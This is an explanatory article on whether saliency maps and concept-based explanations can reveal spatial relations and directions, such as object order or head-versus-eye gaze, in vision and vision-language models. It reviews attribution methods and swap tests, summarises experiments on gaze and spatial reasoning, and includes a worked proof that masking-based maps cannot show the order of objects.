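# Can saliency maps and concept-based explanations show relations and directions in vision models?

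## Where, what and how arranged: the question and its terms

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of an animal head that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, though the lines stay the same. In the version on the Ritsumeikan University page *Reversible figures*, the duck faces left and the rabbit faces right. A German humour magazine printed the earliest known version in 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow used it in 1899. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous in philosophy as an example of seeing one thing *as* another.

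Many researchers who study image-recognition models explain a model's output with a saliency map, an overlay on the input image that shows a score for how much each pixel, patch or region contributed to that output. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) use the duck-rabbit figure to argue that common attribution methods could produce exactly the same map for "duck" as for "rabbit", since both readings rest on the same pixels. The map would show that the head mattered, but not which way it faces.

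The risk is real, but the duck-rabbit drawing is an imperfect example of it because the duck and the rabbit differ in more than direction. In *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of reversal in ambiguous figures. In a realignment, the object's front and back, or its top and bottom, swap while its parts keep their identities, as when a wire-frame cube seems to flip. In a reconstrual, the viewer reinterprets the parts. The duck-rabbit involves both, because the duck's front is the rabbit's back and the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears. An explanation that only named the part "bill" would therefore distinguish the duck from the rabbit without mentioning direction.

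The two readings of the duck-rabbit drawing can give the same map, but they don't have to in a real model. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed the drawing to several vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they identified the attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the input, that pushed the answer hardest towards "bird" or towards "rabbit". The bird heads and the rabbit heads concentrated on different parts of the drawing. These are attention maps, not attribution scores, and Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, their survey of explanation methods for vision, cite earlier work in which attention alone proved misleading. But Takatsuki and colleagues also tested the effect of drawing a red circle on the image. A circle near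 the duck's beak raised the duck-related output, and one near the rabbit's mouth raised the rabbit-related output. These changes in the answer itself fit the attention maps.

### Location, property, arrangement

Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give a cleaner example. Two images contain the same two triangles, set at different angles to each other, and a model correctly sorts the images into different classes. A saliency map highlights both triangles in each image. Naming the highlighted regions does not help, because every region is a "triangle". The angle between the shapes separates the classes, and neither the highlighting nor the names contain it.

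An explanation can answer at least three questions: *where* the evidence is, meaning which pixels or regions affected the output; *what* about those regions mattered, such as their colour, texture or shape; and *how* the parts are arranged or oriented. A saliency map shows where the evidence is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, argued for moving on to *what*, and Tomaszewska and Biecek ask researchers to go on to *how*.

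A saliency map can show where a model found its evidence without showing what that evidence was. Achtibat and colleagues computed a map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, and it highlighted the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the colour of those features had mattered, or their shape, or both, or the position of the body parts relative to one another. In another example, a model estimated people's ages from photographs, and the maps for three faces in three age groups all highlighted the eyes. Further analysis linked the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest partly to heavy wrinkles around the eyes.

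For the duck-rabbit, "the long shapes at the side of the head" describes where, "a bill" describes what, and "the head faces left" describes how the figure is arranged.

### Relations, directions and gaze

A relational concept is a property of two or more parts taken together, such as "left of", "inside" or "same as". In "the cup is left of the bottle", the bottle is the reference object and the cup is the target object. If the two swap places, the sentence becomes false, although the picture contains the same objects. Tomaszewska and Biecek sort spatial relations into distance, inside and outside, order, and orientation, and their examples show how these relations can change the meaning of an image. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a physician, while a person touched only by the end of one is probably a patient. An engine, a carriage and a tunnel, in that order, show a train leaving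 the tunnel; if the engine and carriage swap places, the train is entering it. A man with roses may face a woman or stand with his back to her.

A directional concept is a property with an orientation, such as which way a head or an eye points. It needs only one part. A dog's head that points right still does so when everything else is cut out of the photograph, whereas "left of" has no meaning once one of the two objects is removed. Directions also need a frame of reference, normally the edges of the picture. If the photograph is turned upside down, the head points left, although the dog itself hasn't changed.

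Gaze direction can fall on either side of this line. Newen and colleagues, in labelling a set of ambiguous animal images, define it by

g = e + αd

where e is the position of the eye, d is an arrow of length one in the direction the head points, and α is a constant that makes the drawn arrow long enough to see. Everything in the formula belongs to one animal, so this is a directional concept. (An animal that looks straight out of the picture gets d = (0, 0), since a flat arrow cannot point at the viewer.) "The dog looks at the ball" is a different sort of claim. It brings in a second position, b, and in a flat picture it requires roughly that b = e + αd for *some* positive α, in other words that the ball lies on the line of sight. Roll the ball away and the claim becomes false, although e and d have not changed. That makes it a relational concept, with a direction as one ingredient. An explanation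 could get the dog's head right and still miss it.

The word "gaze" has two meanings in this literature. Many image datasets with gaze annotations record where human viewers looked when examining a picture. Newen and colleagues record where the depicted animal looks, and only the animal's gaze is a property of the image that a model could rely on.

### How attribution methods compute a map

The most direct way to score a region is masking: hide the region and see how far the output falls. Write f(x) for the model's score for some class, say "duck", on the image x. *Occlusion* slides a grey patch across the image and gives each position R the score f(x) − f(x with R hidden). Evidence that occurs twice can slip through, because hiding either copy leaves the other in view, and other methods therefore hide many regions at once. *LIME* cuts the image into superpixels, small patches of similar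 colour and texture, and makes many copies of the image with a random selection of them hidden. It then fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs,

w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the weight wᵢ becomes the score of superpixel i. *RISE* also uses random masks but needs no linear formula: the score of a pixel is the average output over the masks that left that pixel visible.

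*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are a more careful form of masking. What a region adds to the output usually depends on what else is visible, so the method averages its contribution over every order in which one could uncover the regions. With just two regions, A and B, the score of A is

φ(A) = ½[f(A) − f(nothing)] + ½[f(A and B) − f(B)]

where f(A) is the output with only A visible. The exact calculation for n regions needs 2ⁿ masked images, so in practice people sample. A small case shows what the averaging does to a relation. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a cup and a bottle are both visible and 0 otherwise. Each object gets a score of ½. A second model that adds ½ for the cup and ½ for the bottle, with no regard to whether they occur together, gives the same two scores.

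Gradient methods avoid masking. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when pixel i changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel. Raw gradients make noisy maps, as Nguyen and colleagues note. *Integrated Gradients* steadies them by fading the image in from a baseline x′, often plain black, and accumulating the gradient along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

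The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference in output between the image and the baseline. *Grad-CAM* usually starts from the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids called channels, each responding to some pattern wherever it occurs. The method averages the gradient over each grid Aₖ to get a weight wₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ). The map tends to cover whole objects, and it is blurry because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

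*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Under the basic rule, unit j collects relevance from each unit k in the layer above in proportion to what it fed into k:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of a connection. The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer. Every intermediate unit also gets a relevance score, and Achtibat and colleagues use these scores in Concept Relevance Propagation. Their method passes relevance back only through chosen channels, which splits the single map into one map per channel. For a photograph of a dog, they could separate a channel for "fur" from one for "eye" and find that fur had contributed more, which the combined map did not show.

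### Explanations from named concepts

Concept-based explanations use properties a person can name, such as "striped" or "beak", in place of pixels. To find such properties in a model's internal activations, researchers can supply examples of a concept and find a direction that separates them from other images, called a concept activation vector (CAV). They can also use an algorithm to group image segments and then name the groups. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. It first predicts a list of human-defined concepts from the image, then predicts the answer from that list alone. For a skin lesion, the list might include "red colour" and "abnormal border". The list could in principle include "head faces left", but a vocabulary of parts and textures will not contain it. Listing a concept also does not ensure that the model uses the property it names. Nguyen and colleagues cite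 a study that found bottleneck models taking shortcuts in the data and ignoring the defined concepts.

### Encoded, used, shown

Three claims about a model and a property are easy to confuse, but none guarantees the one after it. A model *encodes* a property if someone can recover it from the model's activations. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. Tomaszewska and Biecek reason that if the probe predicts the property well, the information is somewhere in the activations. A model *uses* a property if changing the property, or the activations that carry it, changes the output. An explanation *shows* the property if a reader can tell from the explanation alone that the output depended on the property.

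The duck-rabbit drawing shows that a model can encode information without using it much. When Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, asked several VLMs to describe the drawing, all of them favoured the duck. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined whether LLaVA-1.6-7B also encodes the rabbit. Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary, on the image encoder layer that feeds the language model. Agate then selected 15 units that respond to ducks and 15 that respond to rabbits. Both groups were active in all 12 duck-rabbit images, although 91.7% of the captions mentioned the duck. Artificially strengthening the rabbit units brought the share of rabbit captions to 33.3%, so the rabbit information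 can affect the caption, but by default it mostly does not.

I would be wrong to lean on the 12 out of 12 alone, a careful reader might think, and the doubt is fair.

Agate counted a group of units as active when its activation exceeded its median on plain pictures of the other animal, a threshold that about half of those plain pictures also exceed. The work covers only one model and one training run of the autoencoder, and it does not compare the units with randomly chosen ones. The units distinguish ducks from rabbits, but this does not show whether the model encodes *facing left*.

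Takatsuki and colleagues tested separately what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses. They first translated the activations at each image position directly into words and found some positions that read as "bird" and others that read as "rabbit". When they set those activations to zero, the probability of the corresponding animal in the answer fell to almost nothing, which is evidence that the model uses them. But a property can also be readable at a position that has little effect on the output, as they found for the number of animals. Some positions in a picture of a duck beside a rabbit read as "2", but when they copied the activations at these positions one at a time into the model's run on the duck-rabbit, most had little effect on how many objects it counted or whether it listed both animals.

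An intervention also has to match the property being tested. In the same study, rotating the drawing slightly changed the models' output from duck to rabbit. Rotation preserves the parts and their arrangement relative to each other, so the output depends on orientation. This does not show that the models use "the head faces left", since a tilted bill may look less like a bill.

A model may use the arrangement of features without a saliency map showing that it does. Tomaszewska and Biecek describe two pictures with the same eyes, nose and mouth, one a normal face and the other scrambled. They expect an ordinary convolutional network to label both as faces, and a capsule network, which is designed to keep track of how parts fit together, to reject the scrambled one. They also expect existing saliency methods to highlight the same features for both networks. This is only a prediction, but if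 it holds, nobody could tell from the maps which network used the arrangement. A map can also suggest that a model has learned something it has not. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests in which many methods kept producing similar maps after researchers had randomised the model's weights, so a sensible-looking map was not evidence of anything the model had learned.

Matching maps for the normal and the scrambled face are evidence against a saliency method only if the network's output depended on how the features were arranged. If a network classifies any collection of eyes, nose and mouth as a face, their arrangement doesn't affect its output, so a map that doesn't show the arrangement isn't missing anything.

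## Checking first that the model uses the relation or direction

An explanation is wrong to omit a relation only if the model's output depends on that relation. The first step is therefore to change the relation in an image and compare the outputs. This requires suitable images and the model's answers, but no access to its internals.

The test has to concern the output being explained. If a VLM correctly answers "left" when asked which way a duck faces, that shows it can use direction, but it may still not use direction when it labels the animal a duck.

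### Building the images

The check uses pairs of images that differ in one relation or direction and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For example, the cup is left of the bottle in one image and right of it in the other, with the same objects, table and light. If the output stays the same over many such pairs, there is no evidence that it depends on the relation. If the output changes, the model uses something that changed along with the relation, but not necessarily the relation itself.

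Checking that a model uses a relation is hard mainly because it is nearly impossible to change the relation alone. Swapping a cup and a bottle, for example, also changes each object's position. A model that answers "yes, left of" whenever there is a cup in the left half of the picture can pass this test perfectly. A picture with four slots in a row, numbered from left to right, can separate this strategy from using the relation. Swapping the objects within one half, such as between slots 1 and 2, changes the relation but keeps the cup in the same half, whereas swapping them between slots 2 and 3 changes both.

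| Cup | Bottle | Answer from the relation | Answer from the cup's half of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | slot 2 | yes | yes |
| slot 2 | slot 1 | no | yes |
| slot 3 | slot 4 | yes | no |
| slot 4 | slot 3 | no | no |

Write f₁₂ for the model's score for "the cup is left of the bottle" when the cup is in slot 1 and the bottle in slot 2, and so on. Then

effect of the relation = ½[(f₁₂ − f₂₁) + (f₃₄ − f₄₃)]

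effect of the screen half = ½[(f₁₂ − f₃₄) + (f₂₁ − f₄₃)]

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a model that uses only the relation gets 1 and 0, and a model that uses only the screen half gets 0 and 1. Raw scores are more informative than yes-or-no answers because a score can change a lot without changing the answer.

A model can use object size to tell "in front of" from "behind", because the nearer object usually looks larger. Showing a small object in front of a large one as often as the reverse removes this cue. Co-occurrence is harder to remove. Cups are usually on tables and hardly ever under them, so a model can answer "on" just by recognizing the two objects. Only pictures of a cup under a table will show whether the model is doing this.

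Developers often flip training images left to right at random, to get more out of the same data, and keep the labels unchanged. This does no harm if the task is to recognise dog breeds, but it also trains the model to give the same output whether a dog faces left or right. Such a model's output will probably change little when a test image is mirrored. Mirroring the whole image also reverses the lettering and the background, so it is better to turn only the animal. Because editing can leave traces in the image, the test also needs control images in which the same kind of edit moves things around without changing the relation.

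Scoring the two versions of a question together exposes models that tend to give the same answer to both. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, showed VLMs two photographs of one scene and asked how the camera had moved between them. They then swapped the photographs, which reverses the correct answer. A model that always gives the same answer gets one version right but never reverses its answer. GPT-5, the most consistent model they tested, reversed its answer in only 59.7% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice.

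### Head or eyes: an invented example

A model can often name the object a person is looking at from the direction of the head alone, because people often turn their heads towards what they are looking at. A saliency map that highlights the face therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the head or the eyes. Even a map that highlights only the eyes wouldn't show this, because the position of the eyes within the face also indicates which way the head points.

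Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone takes 100 photographs of a person at a table with four objects. In each one the head points at one object and the eyes at another. The person then poses for 100 more in which head and eyes agree. Here are the answers to expect from four simple models, the last of which uses the head in 40% of photographs and guesses in the rest:

| Model | Conflict: names the object the eyes are on | Conflict: names the object the head points at | Conflict: names another object | Agreement: correct |
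|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-follower | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Head-follower | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Guesser | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Part head-follower, part guesser | 15 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

When the head and eyes point the same way, the eye-follower and the head-follower are indistinguishable. In the conflict photographs, the head-follower does worse than the guesser, and a score well below chance is good evidence that a misleading cue is influencing the answers. The mixed model is harder to recognise from its accuracy, because an unlucky guesser could also get 15 correct answers, but its wrong answers are concentrated on the object that the head points at.

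### Photographs in which head and eyes disagree

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 1,360 real photographs in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025, revised 2026). In each photograph, an actor sits at a table with two to four objects and looks at one of them. For the "natural" photographs, he turned his head as he liked. For the "congruent" ones, he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. For the "incongruent" ones, he kept his head still and looked at each of the other objects in turn, so only his eyes differ from one photograph to the next. The researchers also varied the camera angle and the spacing of the objects.

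Each model answered a multiple-choice question that listed the names of the objects in random order. It answered 16 different wordings of the question for every photograph, giving 21,760 answers per model. The researchers pre-registered the study by publicly filing the design, sample size and analysis in advance, so they could not pick a convenient test after seeing the answers.

They tested five VLMs, along with two systems built for gaze: Gaze-LLE, a vision model trained to locate what a person is looking at, and a special gaze function in the VLM Moondream2. The human figures come from a pilot study, in which 59 people answered questions about 900 other photographs and got 89% right. In an earlier round on the same 900 photographs, 94 of 111 VLMs did not do significantly better than chance, which was about 42%. Accuracy on the natural photographs was as follows:

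| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (pilot photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2, gaze function | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 64% | 43% | 29% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The pilot photographs were about as hard as the natural ones, so the comparison with humans is reasonable. But no participant saw the incongruent photographs, and how well people would do on them is unknown.

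To find out whether the head was misleading the models, the researchers compared photographs where the head and eyes pointed in the same direction with photographs where they pointed in different directions. Every model was less accurate when the directions differed, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 45% to 28%. Every model also made larger errors as the eyes moved further from the object the head pointed at, and tended to repeat its answer when only the eyes had changed. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer for every photograph in about 58% of the sets where only the eyes changed, compared with roughly 20% expected by chance.

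The fourth and most demanding comparison was whether models chose the object the head pointed toward more often than the object the eyes pointed toward, among answers that named one of the two. GPT-5.2 chose the head's object 62% of the time when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together. Qwen3-VL (57% overall) and the two gaze systems also preferred the head's object, while GPT-4o, GLM and InternLM showed no such preference.

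A further test checked whether the eyes had any effect by measuring whether the models' answers moved away from the head's object as the eyes did. Qwen3-VL's answers did not. GPT-5.2 showed a slight effect when the objects were far apart, but it was no longer significant over all spacings. GPT-4o, GLM and InternLM did respond to the eyes. These three models might choose at random between the head's object and the eyes' object, or they might get only a rough direction from the eyes. If they chose at random, the distance between the two objects should not matter. GPT-4o chose the head's object less often as the eyes moved further away from it, which fits the rough-direction explanation.

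Zhang and colleagues accordingly class GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL and Gaze-LLE as "head-only", and GPT-4o, InternLM and Moondream2 as "head-dominant". GLM fits neither description.

VLMs rely more on the head than on the eyes, but saying that they follow the head overstates how well they read it. When head and eyes agree, the head alone gives the answer, yet GPT-5.2 got only 45% right. GPT-5.2 also never changed its answer in 58% of sets, which shows that the eyes had no effect there. It chose the head's object in only half of those sets, or about 29% of all sets. In the other half it kept choosing a different object, perhaps because it misjudged the head or favoured a particular item, so those answers don't show that the head had an effect.

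Gaze-LLE behaves more like the head-following model in the invented example. On a held-out part of the photographs, a smaller version scored 63% when the head and eyes pointed the same way and 16% when they didn't, which is worse than the 25% or more that guessing would give.

### Other explanations for the result

Low resolution does not seem to be the cause. Humans coped with images of 448 by 448 pixels, and sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. On a sample of 100 photographs, it scored 39% at 448 pixels, 34% at 896 and 39% at 1,024. The models could also tell the objects apart, since listing them from left to right in the question raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

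Zhang and colleagues' instruction to answer without writing out any reasoning is a more serious worry. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt made a large difference to how well Qwen3-VL-8B located what people were looking at. With a plain prompt, the direction from the person to the predicted point was off by 48.5° on average. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the error to 36.2°, and a prompt with two worked examples reduced it to 30.7°. Some of Zhang and colleagues' prompts spelled out the steps (find the face, find the eyes, trace the line of sight) with almost no benefit, but those prompts also told the model not to report its reasoning. Their findings therefore apply to answers given without written reasoning, and a model that reasons at length may use the eyes more.

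They suspect that the bias comes from the training data, in which head and eyes mostly point the same way. To check this, they trained the smaller Gaze-LLE further on some of their own photographs. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 34% on incongruent photographs and from 63% to 70% on congruent ones. This is encouraging, but they split the photographs at random, so the model was tested on people and rooms it had seen in training.

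Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze4HRI*, offer a stronger test of the same idea. They asked about 50 people to hold their heads at fixed angles and look at marked points, and used motion capture to measure the true directions. For each person they fitted a line,

error = α + β × (angle between head and gaze)

A model that reports the head's direction as the gaze direction is wrong by exactly the angle between the two, so its slope β is 1, while a model that reads the eyes correctly has a slope of 0. Among specialised gaze networks, MCGaze had an average slope of 0.99, almost the same as a model that reports only the head's direction. GazeTR had a slope of 0.38 after training on Gaze360 and −0.05 after training on ETH-X-Gaze, which covers many more combinations of head and gaze direction. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training data. PureGaze had a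 slope of about 0.05 with either dataset, so training data is not the only factor.

### How well current models handle gaze

General-purpose models do much better than chance at identifying gaze direction in ordinary photographs, and models trained for the task do better still. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces 489,000 question-and-answer pairs built from GazeFollow, an older collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked what each person was looking at. One task is to choose which of eight directions a person is looking in. On a sample of the test questions, GPT-5 got 43.6% right, Claude 4 Opus 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, reached 85.2% after training on VL4Gaze.

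Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Eyes on VLM* reports an average angular error of 16.4° for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4° for ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, compared with 11.0° for the best specialised model. The most recent scores are from *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 VLMs in November 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the correct direction out of four 78.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.3%. The researchers' own small model, trained on gaze, scored 86.3%, while the general model they built it from scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. Gemini, GPT and the gaze-trained model were almost equally good at judging whether a person is making eye contact with the camera, scoring 84.0%, 82.4% and 84.7%.

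None of these scores shows that a model uses the eyes. In everyday photographs, a model can usually infer gaze direction from the head, and perhaps from an eye-catching object nearby. Zhang and colleagues point out that Gaze-LLE and Moondream2 both perform at human level on GazeFollow. Yet both relied on the head when the head and eyes pointed in different directions. VL4Gaze uses the same photographs as GazeFollow, so a high score on it may not reflect use of the eyes either.

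*PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised model that processes a separate crop of the head alongside the whole scene. Without further training, versions of it scored between 72% and 76% on Zhang and colleagues' harder photographs, where Gaze-LLE scored 45%. That is a large gain, but the overall score combines photographs in which the head helps with incongruent ones, in which it misleads. One would want the model's accuracy on the incongruent photographs alone before concluding that it follows the eyes.

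### Left, right and other simple relations

Newer VLMs identify simple spatial relations much better than older ones. In 2023, leading VLMs struggled with WhatsUp, a test in which the model has to pick the caption with the correct preposition for an image. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5 averaged 98.1% over its three parts and Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 93.2%, against an estimated 98.8% for humans. The older model BLIP-2 had scored 46.8%, barely above the 41.7% expected from guessing. GPT-5 was less reliable on a set of indoor scenes that Deng and colleagues labelled themselves, where it chose the correct one of six relations between two objects in 87.0% of cases.

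Scores that high make it likely that a frontier model uses the arrangement of the objects when asked about it directly. They do not rule out the screen-half strategy, which works whenever the two objects are on opposite sides of the centre.

Accuracy also drops quickly in busier pictures. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about real scenes with an average of 21 objects, more than half of them partly hidden. With four options per question, GPT-5-mini scored 62.7% on relative position and 60.4% on orientation. No model scored above 55% overall, while humans scored 87.6%. A model that passes the test with a cup and a bottle on an empty table may therefore fail it on a crowded one, so the test pairs should resemble the images being explained.

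## What a saliency map can and cannot say about a relation

Suppose a model passes the swap tests, so its output depends on the cup being left of the bottle. A saliency map for one of the photographs will probably highlight the cup and the bottle. For most methods that work by masking, a reader who has only the map cannot work out that their order mattered. An example with two coloured blocks proves this.

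### What highlighting leaves out

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of information that highlighting conveys badly or not at all. The first is the value of a feature. A map can show that a model classified an emotion from the area around the eye, but not whether the eye was wide open or the lid was tight. The second is absence. A model may classify someone as not a terrorist because he is holding a flower and no weapon, but there are no weapon pixels to highlight. (Some methods mark pixels that count against a class, but those pixels still have to be in the picture.) The third is relations. If a map highlights a green block and a blue block, it doesn't show whether the classification depended only on both blocks being present or also on the green one sitting on the blue one.

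When a feature value matters, such as how wide an eye is open, the reader can at least see that value in the highlighted region. The eye may also be brown and slightly wet, though, and the map doesn't show which of these properties mattered. A relation has no pixels of its own, so naming the regions added no information in Tomaszewska and Biecek's pair of images, which show the same two triangles at different angles.

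The same gap appears in medical work. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from scans of healthy people, and used LRP to map its decisions. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They warn that the maps do not show whether it responded to shrinkage in a region or to the region's shape. Nor do the maps show interactions, such as whether a pattern in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, might count as evidence only if another structure looks a certain way. They also measured the volume of the hippocampus separately and found that, among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have higher LRP scores there (a correlation of −0.56). That makes shrinkage a plausible reason for the scores, but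 the evidence for it came from the volume measurements, and they draw no causal conclusion.

### Two models with the same map

Take a picture with a green block on the left and a blue block on the right, on a plain background. The *presence model* outputs 1 if a picture contains a green block and a blue block, and 0 otherwise. The *order model* outputs 1 only if a green block is left of a blue one. Both output 1 for this picture. Now mask the blocks in every possible combination:

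| Visible blocks | Presence model | Order model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0 |
| green and blue | 1 | 1 |

The columns are identical because masking hides blocks without moving them, so the green block is on the left whenever both are visible. A method that uses only the models' outputs for masked versions of this picture therefore can't distinguish the two models and must give them the same map.

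The scores themselves depend on the method. For Shapley values, the formula for two regions gives the green block ½[0 − 0] + ½[1 − 0] = ½, and the blue block gets ½ in the same way. For the other masking methods, if each region is visible in half of the masks and LIME weights all its copies equally, the scores are:

| Method | Green block | Blue block | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
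| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| LIME | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| RISE | ½ | ½ | ¼ |

Each row holds for both the presence model and the order model. LIME's usual weighting may change its numbers, but it changes them equally for both models.

A more sophisticated masking method would not help. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including all four in the table, share one structure. Each is defined by how it removes parts of the input, what it measures about the model, and how it summarises the results. The summary depends only on a list of values, one for each set of visible parts, so if two models have the same list, any way of summarising it gives the same result for both.

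As the cup and the bottle showed, Shapley values can't distinguish a joint effect from two separate ones. An interaction score can, because the difference appears in the list of outputs for the masked pictures, where a model that adds ½ for each visible block gives 0, ½, ½ and 1. The order of the blocks is a different problem, because it isn't in the list and no score computed from the list can recover it. One extra picture with the blocks swapped would distinguish the presence model, which still outputs 1, from the order model, which outputs 0.

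Networks like the order model are easy to train. Rabold and colleagues trained a small one on pictures of coloured squares to recognise "green left of blue", and it classified 93.5% of the validation pictures correctly. It scored two pictures that fitted the rule at 90% and 94%, and one that broke it at 0.3%. As well as using LIME's map to explain the network, they swapped squares, recorded how the output changed, and had a program derive a logical rule from the results.

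The argument also applies to some directions. One model might output 1 for any complete arrow, and another only for a complete arrow pointing right. Masking can remove the tip or the shaft of a right-pointing arrow but can't reverse it, so the two models give the same output for every masked version. If the second model instead needed only the tip, its map would be lopsided, which may be a clue to direction. Direction scores for maps build on that possibility.

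### Where the proof stops

The proof requires that whatever covers a hidden block does not itself look like a block. Grey or black patches usually meet this condition. Covert and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, replaces hidden parts with the corresponding parts of other images. Those parts may contain blocks, so KernelSHAP may not meet the condition.

A row of three cells shows what can happen. The picture is *empty, green, blue*, and the method fills hidden cells from another picture, *blue, empty, empty*. If it hides the two outer cells, the result is *blue, green, empty*. That picture contains both blocks in the wrong order, so the presence model outputs 1 and the order model outputs 0. They agree on the other seven combinations. The Shapley values come out as follows:

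| | Left cell (empty) | Middle cell (green) | Right cell (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence model | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Order model | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The maps now differ, but only because the fill happened to rearrange the blocks. A reader with one of these maps would struggle to infer from a value of −1/6 for an empty cell that the model ignores order.

Gradient methods are outside the proof as well. Because gradients cover every pixel, including those where there is no block at present, they can pick up things that masking misses. To see how much of this reaches the map, take a row of four cells and write gᵢ and bᵢ for the amounts of green and blue in cell i. Smooth versions of the two models are

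presence = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)

order = the sum of gᵢbⱼ over all pairs in which cell i is left of cell j

Put the green block in cell 2 and the blue block in cell 3, so that both models output 1. The gradients are:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence model: adding green | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presence model: adding blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order model: adding green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
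| Order model: adding blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The order is visible before the colours are merged, because extra blue raises the order model's output only to the right of the green block. But a saliency map has one number per pixel, so the colours must be merged, often by keeping the largest value. This gives 1, 1, 1, 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives both models the same map. Each block scores ½, and the empty cells score zero because they match the baseline.

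Real networks are more complicated than these formulas, and the gradient map of a network that uses order may well differ from that of a network that doesn't. But someone explaining a model usually has only one network and one map, without a matching network for comparison.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, meet both conditions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models share the same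 scores but behave differently, and no test based on such scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output changes when one feature changes.

The theorem is about changes to one feature, whereas swapping two blocks changes many pixels at once, so the two-block result is not a special case of it. It is also mainly a worst-case result. It concerns tests that must work for every model in the class, which is a strict requirement, and it does not rule out methods that work under extra assumptions. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out. For a relation, that means a rearrangement test.

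### Maps from networks trained on distance and orientation

Tomaszewska and Biecek tried five attribution methods on networks trained on spatial tasks. They fine-tuned the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets. The networks had to classify photographs taken from a car (KITTI) by the distance to the nearest vehicle, and simple drawn shapes (dSprites) by their angle. The researchers then made maps for correct answers with raw gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values), Occlusion and LIME.

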